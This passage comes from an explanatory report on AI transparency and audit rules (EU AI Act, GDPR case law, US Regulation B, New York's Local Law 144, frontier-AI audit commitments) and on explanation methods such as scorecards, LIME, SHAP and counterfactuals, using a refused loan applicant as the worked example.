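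The articles also differ in whom they inform. Article 13 is written for the deployer, so a lender that built its own model would be writing instructions for itself. Article 50 would require the lender to tell applicants that they are chatting with a machine, unless this is obvious, but not to explain why they were refused. Only Article 86 entitles applicants to an explanation of the decision.

### IEEE 7001 and levels of transparency

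Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent", which is open to interpretation. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, instead defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. It defines them separately for five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system could therefore reach level 4 for users but only level 1 for the public.

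At level 3 for users, the system must have a function that briefly and immediately explains what it has just done. The loan officer might click on a refusal and see that high debt was the main reason. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation, for instance if the same applicant had less debt.

A tester can find out in minutes whether these functions exist, and a lender buying a system can write "level 3 for users" into the contract. But IEEE 7001 does not specify which level the lender needs, and a system's explanation button could give wrong explanations. The standard also has no separate category for the loan applicant, who does not operate the system but has more at stake than a bystander.

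### Reasons for a refused loan

Refused applicants can already use older laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

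The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender, for example, could tell the applicant how much lower their debt would have had to be to change the result.

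Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender can argue that it does not apply if a loan officer seriously reconsiders each case. The Court limited this argument in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act will also cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

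US law is more specific about the letter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The letter cannot just say that the applicant scored below 600, because Regulation B expressly rejects failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason. The reasons logged in the example, high debt relative to income and short time in the job, would be acceptable if they were the ones that actually lowered the score.

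Regulation B has no exception for models that are hard to interpret. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, proposed narrowing its rules on indirect discrimination, but the proposal would not change the duty to give reasons. Applicants still learn less under that duty than they might under the European judgment, because a reason such as "high debt for income" does not tell them how much debt would have been acceptable.

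### Duties to commission an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was among the first laws to require audits of decision-making software. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500.

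The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under discrimination law.

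US states have begun to require audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

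*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. This gives the auditor definite criteria, but it also makes the audit easier to pass for a company that promises little. Publishing the plans helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare what different companies promise.

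California has started by regulating AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new laws there. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors. The coalition advised lawmakers on some of this legislation.

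The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

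On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They are to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to hold the board review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor may start work a month before the company has written the standards it will be checked against.

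### Evidence of compliance

The best evidence on whether employers follow an audit law comes from New York. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search for the documents that 391 employers would have to publish if Local Law 144 covered them. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

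Some of the 95 percent may have used no such tool. Others could decide that theirs was exempt, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights the output above every other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell these cases from a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call null compliance. The law's true compliance rate therefore cannot be determined from public documents.

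Lara Groves and colleagues heard a similar account when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). The interviewees described a definition so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but they help explain why the students found so little.

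The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. Even with a working helpline, complaints would not have revealed most violations, because candidates who never receive a notice don't know they have a reason to complain.

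The British government has struggled to follow its own transparency rule. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, asks public bodies to publish a short summary and a longer technical description of software that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

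Departments have published more records since, but it is hard to know how many are missing without a list of every tool in scope. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 32 already used AI. Some of those uses would not need a record, and a single body might need several. The standard also carries no fines, and departments know better than anyone else which tools they have left out.

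### Binding detail or flexible norms

New York's experience is a good argument for precise rules about who is covered. The city could have required every employer that uses a scoring tool to publish either an audit or a short statement of why it needs none. The statement would have taken an exempt employer an hour to write, and publishing neither would have been evidence of a violation.

Specifying the measurement precisely has been less useful. Local Law 144 tells auditors exactly how to calculate bias by sex, race and ethnicity but leaves out age and disability. An employer could comply fully with the law while its software rejected nearly everyone over 50, and auditors would not have to check for this unless the city changed the law.

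The EU tried to avoid that problem by leaving the details to standards, which committees can revise more easily than legislators can amend an act. When the standards were late, the legislators postponed the duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendment only postponed the problem. But detail can also save companies work. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations developing AI. They call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. A small lender without a legal department may well prefer a list of events to log to a general duty it has to interpret.

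Flexible norms are easier to agree on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the White House accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. But companies can abandon voluntary norms at any time, much as AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its energy use.

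Audits need binding rules more than most disclosures do, because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor calls for rules for the profession so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The auditor would profit from such rules, but the argument is sound, because a company that wants a clean report has good reason to hire whoever asks the fewest questions.

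A sensible division would have the law set who is covered, what they must publish and by when, and who may audit them, while standards specify the tests. Regulation B comes close to this for explanations. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, when many lenders still used paper scorecards. Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and accurate but doesn't prescribe how to find them, so it can apply to a machine-learning model without being rewritten.

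## How do explanation techniques show why a decision was made?

A lender has two ways to find the reasons that Regulation B requires. Its engineers can build a model simple enough that people can read the reasons directly from it. Or they can build whatever model predicts best, then run a separate procedure to explain its output.

One refused applicant is enough to compare the techniques. This applicant has heavy debts and several late payments, is average in every other respect, and scores 540, well short of 600. The lender's engineers rerun the model, replacing the applicant's debt, payment history or both with those of the average applicant, and get four scores:

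| Debt | Payment history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 620 |
| Applicant's | Average | 590 |
| Average | Applicant's | 610 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 540 |

The debt alone lowers the score by 30 points and the late payments alone lower it by 10, but together they lower it by 80. The other 40 points come from an interaction, because the model takes more off for late payments when the applicant also has large debts. The techniques differ largely in how they handle those 40 points.

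### Models that people can read

A scorecard gives points for certain facts about a person, and the user adds up the points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces scorecards back to at least 1928, when the Burgess model predicted who would violate parole. The model added points to a person's risk score for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the model could see which criteria to object to, though its readability did not make it fair.

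Mathematically, a scorecard is a sum with small whole-number coefficients:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Algorithms can now use data to choose both the lines of the card and the points for each line. Rudin gives a five-line example that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older takes one away, and the other three lines add points for prior arrests. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3 percent. These figures fit the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so a user only has to add up the points and look up the risk in a short table.

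A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. Rudin prints one that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. To find it, the software searched for the list with the lowest value of:

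share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the software keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the software find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

Additive models are more flexible. They replace each coefficient with a curve:

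score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

A linear model subtracts the same number of points for every extra thousand of debt. In an additive model, the curve for debt might stay flat up to 5,000 and then drop steeply, and the lender can print it as a graph. The best-known version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research, builds each curve from many small decision trees. It is available in the free software package that *InterpretML* (2019) describes. *FlagGAM* (2026) proposes building the curves from rules and reports that other researchers have used neural networks.

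To explain a decision, the lender reads each curve's value for the applicant. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact because they consist of the same numbers the model adds up.

A model that only adds separate curves cannot reproduce the four scores in the table. It would subtract 30 points for debt and 10 for late payments, giving this applicant 580. Engineers can add a term for the combination of debt and late payments, worth −40 here, and display it as a coloured grid. A few such terms are manageable, but each one makes the model harder to read.

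A model's size also affects how easy it is to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of readable methods, limited decision trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of branching points. Even a tree with six levels of yes-or-no questions can have 64 endings. A reader who understands every line of a model still doesn't learn from it whether debt causes default or whether default within a year was a sensible target.

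### Local approximation with LIME

If the model is too complicated to read, engineers can approximate it in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does this with a simple stand-in model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs:

1. The software makes many variations of the applicant, for instance with less debt or fewer late payments.
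2. It runs each variation through the lender's model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to variations that resemble the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores.
5. It reports the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, the software looks for the simple model *g* that minimises:

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

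The lender's model is *f*, each variation is *z*, and π(*z*) is its weight. Ω(*g*) penalizes the complexity of *g*, much like the penalty for each rule in a rule list. The result describes roughly how the score responds to small changes in this applicant's details, and it may be quite wrong for anyone else.

The weights have a large effect on the answer. Suppose the engineers use only the four cases in the table. They give the real applicant a weight of 1, a case with one replacement a weight of *w*, and the case with both replacements a weight of *w*². Fitting a linear model to the four scores then gives:

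| *w* | Effect of debt | Effect of late payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −30 |
| 0.5 | −57 | −37 |
| 0.1 | −66 | −46 |

As *w* shrinks, the results approach −70 and −50, which are the effects of changing one thing about the real applicant while leaving the other alone. The lender's model is the same in every row. The data don't determine how wide the neighbourhood should be, so a lender that wants late payments to look less important can pick a wide one.

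A linear stand-in also cannot represent the interaction. With *w* = 1, it predicts 550 for an applicant who scored 540. Engineers should therefore report how well the stand-in fits, along with its coefficients.

Some variations can be impossible. If the software changes each feature separately, it may produce a 19-year-old who has spent 20 years in the same job. The lender's model will score this person anyway, and that score will influence the explanation. The software also usually draws its variations at random, so two runs can give slightly different results.

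### Dividing up the score with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its contributors. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used his solution as the basis of SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the contributors and divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline among them.

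For this applicant the baseline is 620 and the difference is −80. The software starts from the average applicant, puts in the real applicant's features one at a time, and notes how much the score moves at each step. The order matters because of the interaction, so the software tries every order and takes the average:

| Order | Change from debt | Change from late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
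| Debt first: 620 → 590 → 540 | −30 | −50 | −80 |
| Late payments first: 620 → 610 → 540 | −70 | −10 | −80 |
| Average | −50 | −30 | −80 |

The debt gets −50 and the late payments get −30. Each has received its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

For a model with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's own values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the fraction is always ½.

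Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the score has a certain set of desirable properties, of which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists three. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the whole difference. Missingness means that an absent feature gets nothing. Consistency means that a feature's share cannot shrink if engineers change the model so that the feature has a larger effect in every combination. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley shares to an improvised formula, but engineers must still choose a baseline and a way to calculate *v*(*S*).

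The number of feature combinations also grows quickly, from four with two features to more than a billion with 30, so SHAP software usually approximates. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values, and it assumes that the features are independent. Another version, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to reduce the computation.

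### The choices behind a Shapley share

A Shapley share describes part of a difference from a baseline, so it depends on the comparison group. If the lender compared this applicant with people who have equally heavy debts but average payment histories, the baseline would be 590, the debt would get a share of zero and the late payments would get −50. Both explanations are correct, but a letter based on the second would not mention the debt. A lender should therefore name its comparison group and keep it the same for every applicant.

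Engineers also must decide how to leave a feature out, because most models cannot run with a blank field. They usually fill the gap with values from other people. If they draw these values without regard to the applicant's other features, they create the same impossible people as LIME. If they draw only values that are plausible given the other features, the people are realistic, but a feature can get a share even though the model never uses it. Suppose the model does not use age, but young applicants tend to have more late payments. Knowing that an applicant is 22 then lowers the expected score, so age gets a negative share. An auditor could easily mistake this for proof that the model uses age.

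Correlated features can also change which reason ranks first. Suppose the lender's model uses both total debt and monthly repayments, which rise and fall together, and gives them equal weight. The −50 for debt would then split into −25 for each. Late payments, at −30, would move to the top of the list and might become the main reason in the letter, although the applicant and the score had not changed. Grouping related features before calculating the shares prevents this.

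### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a small change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with 3,000 less debt, we would have approved your loan". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind for automated decisions in 2017. The engineers first decide which features may change and how to measure the size of a change. The software then searches for the nearest version of the applicant that passes the threshold, and the lender reports the difference. For the lender, the search is:

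minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ 600 and *x*′ being a permitted change

Here *x* is the real applicant, *x*′ is the altered one, and *d* is the distance between them.

For the applicant who scored 540, the lender can recalculate the score with each problem fixed separately. Average debt would raise it to 610, which is enough for approval, while an average payment history would raise it to 590, which is not enough. Fixing both gives 620, but that is a larger change than necessary. Even reducing the debt to average is more than the applicant needs, because it adds 70 points and approval requires only 60. If the score rose evenly as the debt fell, paying off six-sevenths of the excess would be enough.

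The late payments thus got a share of −30, yet removing them would not have changed the decision. Knowing what counted towards a score is different from knowing what to change, and an applicant who confuses the two can make a serious mistake. For example, someone who reads the Shapley share of −50 as the gain from clearing the debt would expect a score of 590 and another refusal. The score would actually be 610, because clearing the debt also removes the whole interaction.

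The threshold has a similar effect. If the lender approved everyone with a score of 580 or more, fixing either problem would have been enough. With a threshold of 615, the applicant would have had to fix both. The Shapley shares would be −50 and −30 in each case, because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Which changes are small, and which are possible

Measuring distance means comparing features that have no common unit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies. Suppose debts typically vary by 8,000 and time in a job by 40 months. Paying off 4,000 and staying in the job for another 20 months would then count as equally large changes, since each is half the typical variation. But an applicant might be able to pay off the debt by selling a car, while staying in the job takes nearly two years. As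 Rudin points out, the smallest change may differ from person to person, and the lender's data does not show who has a car to sell.

When the lender writes to applicants, it should not suggest changes they cannot make. Applicants cannot choose to be older, and late payments stay in a credit record until enough time has passed. The lender also has to consider what else a change would affect. An applicant who takes a better-paid job goes back to zero months in the job, which may lose them more points than the extra income adds.

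A refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and choosing which one to give the applicant gives the lender some power. The lender could recommend a change that suits its own business, such as moving other debts to one of its own loans. Offering a few different counterfactuals would make this harder.

A counterfactual also holds for only one version of the model and one threshold. The lender may change both before the applicant returns, so an applicant who makes the suggested changes could still be refused. An applicant whose changes raise the score to exactly 600 would fail again after the slightest drop in income, so it is sensible to aim for a slightly higher score.

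### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin thinks that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. By a black box she means a model that people cannot follow because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Her central argument is against explaining a black box with a second model that stands in for it. If the stand-in always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which.

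A stand-in can predict the original's output well while misrepresenting how the original works. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in that used race could imitate the model closely. An explanation based on the stand-in would give a defendant's race as the reason for the prediction, although the model never used race. Rudin believes ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism does not apply to the simpler comparison of scores with what defendants went on to do.

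This argument is convincing against LIME but weaker against counterfactuals. "With average debt, the score would have been 610" is a statement about the lender's actual model, and anyone with access can check it by running the model again. Exact Shapley values also come from the model itself. But both methods leave out a lot. An applicant with an accurate counterfactual may still not know how the lender treats anyone else.

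Rudin also has practical objections. Staff often know something that is not in the data. Suppose a loan officer learns that the applicant was in hospital when the late payments happened. With a readable model, the officer can see how many points those payments took off and work out that the applicant would still score only 590 without them. If the model were a black box, the officer would need software that can rerun the case.

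Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors correctly 99 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail.

Rudin considers two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She admits that either would meet resistance, because companies can charge for a secret model but would struggle to charge for three short rules, and because building a good readable model takes time and expertise.

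### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and debt. If the trade-off were real, it would matter to applicants as well as lenders, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models, spotting faults in the data and correcting them.

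*TabArena*, a continually updated comparison of models for data in tables, allows a more direct test. For Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, the usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC. In lending, this is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four of their 51 datasets concern credit:

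| Dataset | Best result | EBM | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.841 |
| heloc (home equity loans) | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| credit-g (German loans) | 0.796 | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| credit_card_clients_default | 0.788 | 0.783 | 0.745 |

The EBM, run here with its default settings, scores 0.002 to 0.006 below the best result, which means it correctly orders two to six fewer of every thousand pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. On the German data, the gap is much smaller than the variation between test runs of about 0.02. Linear models fall considerably further behind, by up to 0.043 on credit card defaults, so a lender that insists on the simplest possible formula ranks borrowers less accurately.

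The loss of accuracy can be large outside lending. On a dataset of protein properties, the EBM's typical error was 46 percent higher than the best model's. Interactions between features probably matter more in that dataset, and a model that mostly adds up separate curves cannot capture them all.

The competition has also improved since 2025. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a more recent *TabArena* ranking of 99 methods. The leaders are now foundation models for tables, which train on many artificial datasets in advance. A lender would give such a model its past loans as examples, and the model would score new applicants without any further training. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess:

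| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a widely used black box built from decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

An Elo rating reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. The difference of 703 points means that Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98 percent of datasets, but each win could be tiny. The last column is more useful because it shows how large the differences in error are. On average, the best method's error on a dataset is 20.6 percent below the EBM's and 17.1 percent below LightGBM's. The EBM is therefore only a little worse than black boxes like LightGBM that many companies already use, but both are well behind the newest models.

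These averages cover all 51 datasets, and results on credit data may differ. On GiveMeSomeCredit in 2025, the best error, measured as 1 minus the AUC, was only about 2 percent below the EBM's. Foundation models may have widened that gap since, but they may also help to close it. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

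A lender cannot easily tell in advance which readable model to choose. Billa and colleagues tested seven readable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The EBM had a slight advantage, but the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

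The lender will therefore have to try several models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or decision tree, moving on to additive models, and measuring the gain in performance at each step. A lender that does this will have the figures that Rudin's milder law would require. On present evidence she is right about lending, and a lender that wants to use a black box should have to show what it gains on its own data.

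### Which explanation suits whom

An explanation usually serves applicants best when it gives the main reasons for the refusal and a counterfactual limited to changes they can make. The counterfactual helps them decide what to do next, while the reasons let them notice a mistake, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else, which a counterfactual about debt would not reveal.

A loan officer needs to see how the parts of a score combine, so a scorecard or an additive model is the best choice. If the lender uses a black-box model, Shapley shares are a reasonable substitute, provided the screen shows the comparison group and the officer can change an input and rerun the case.

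The provider's engineers mainly look for faults that affect many people. Additive models are very good for this because engineers can see at a glance if a curve rewards people for missing payments. With a black box, engineers can calculate Shapley shares for thousands of applicants and look for odd patterns. LIME is useful for a quick check during development, but its results depend on the width of the neighbourhood, so it is a poor basis for a letter.

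Auditors can also use counterfactuals, but they are interested in changes an applicant can't act on, such as a different age. They should run these tests themselves, because the explanations from the lender's software depend on the baseline and distance measure the lender chose, and their accuracy has to be tested separately.

The public gains little from explanations of single decisions. A published scorecard or set of curves is more useful, because it shows how the lender would treat anyone, including people who have never applied.

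## Are these explanations accurate, and do they help people?

Researchers test separately whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the model's output, and whether it helps people make better decisions. A faithful explanation may not help anyone, and people can be convinced by one that describes the model wrongly. Popular techniques have failed many tests of faithfulness. In experiments, people given explanations have usually done little better than people shown only the prediction.

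### How researchers test faithfulness

Testing explanations is difficult because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. For that reason, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, most measures give only a rough idea of how techniques compare.

The most popular measure is the deletion test. Engineers replace the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, one by one, and measure how fast the output changes. For the applicant who scored 540, replacing the debt with the average raises the score to 610, while replacing the late payments raises it only to 590. An explanation that ranks debt first therefore does better on the test. But if the engineers take their neutral values from borrowers with equally heavy debts and average payment histories, replacing the debt changes nothing, and an explanation that ranks late payments first does better.

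Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in image recognition. They compared more than 15 techniques on over 2,000 images, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that the ranking changes in this way for a simple linear model. If the tester fills in zeros, one of the best techniques is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the real case. If the tester adds random noise instead, the best is the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity only at the real case.

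Deletion also produces strange inputs, and a model's output may change because of the strangeness rather than the missing information. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately wrong technique called Fake-CAM can score higher than leading techniques on existing measures. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the top-ranked features, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. That solves the problem of strange inputs, but the test is then run on a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

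Another approach is to damage the model and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for maps that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In one test they replaced the model's trained values with random ones. In the other they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that the model could only memorise them. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the model's values were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any trained model. People had found such maps convincing because the outlines fell on the right objects.

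Later work made the verdicts less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The result also depends on how the tester measures change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, which suggests a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as a complementary diagnostic, which seems right, because a technique must respond to the model to explain it but can do so and still describe it wrongly.

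When the correct explanation of a model is unknown, engineers can test an explanation technique on a model whose workings they already know. A lender's engineers might write a formula that takes 30 points off an applicant's score for heavy debt and ignores age, then check whether the technique recovers this. They would still have to decide what counts as correct, because one version of Shapley values is designed to attribute part of the effect to age if age is correlated with debt. A technique that passes this test on a short formula may also still fail on the lender's real model.

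### When techniques disagree

Two explanation techniques can give different reasons for the same refusal, and someone then has to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

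Krishna and colleagues then compared six techniques on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of techniques ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset, which has twenty features compared with seven in COMPAS. The team also showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. In 86 percent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite technique, or did not know what to do.

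Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that many of these disagreements arise because the techniques calculate different things, not because of errors. For example, the Shapley share of the refused applicant's debt changes with the comparison group. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an explanation also states its assumptions. This would help an expert reader, but a lender could still pick the comparison group that suits it.

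Some disagreement is just noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. An engineer who runs LIME only once may mistake this variation for a real difference.

Defenders of these techniques recommend cross-checking, and 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always use several techniques. Cross-checking makes sense if the techniques address the same question in different ways. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images in Krishna and colleagues' tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but both work by running altered inputs through the model and could make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the techniques agree. That could make explanations easier to use, but it would also deprive auditors of disagreement as a warning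 sign.

Retraining creates another kind of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally useful for prediction, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable when engineers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. Rankings were unstable under retraining in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In the paper's credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income could each come out as the most important feature in about half of 20 training runs on the same data.

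They recommend averaging the results of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing. This helps show what matters in the data, but it is less useful for a refusal letter, because the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. Their rankings also measure importance across many people, so the main reason given to an individual may change more or less often than the rankings do.

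### What feature shares cannot reveal

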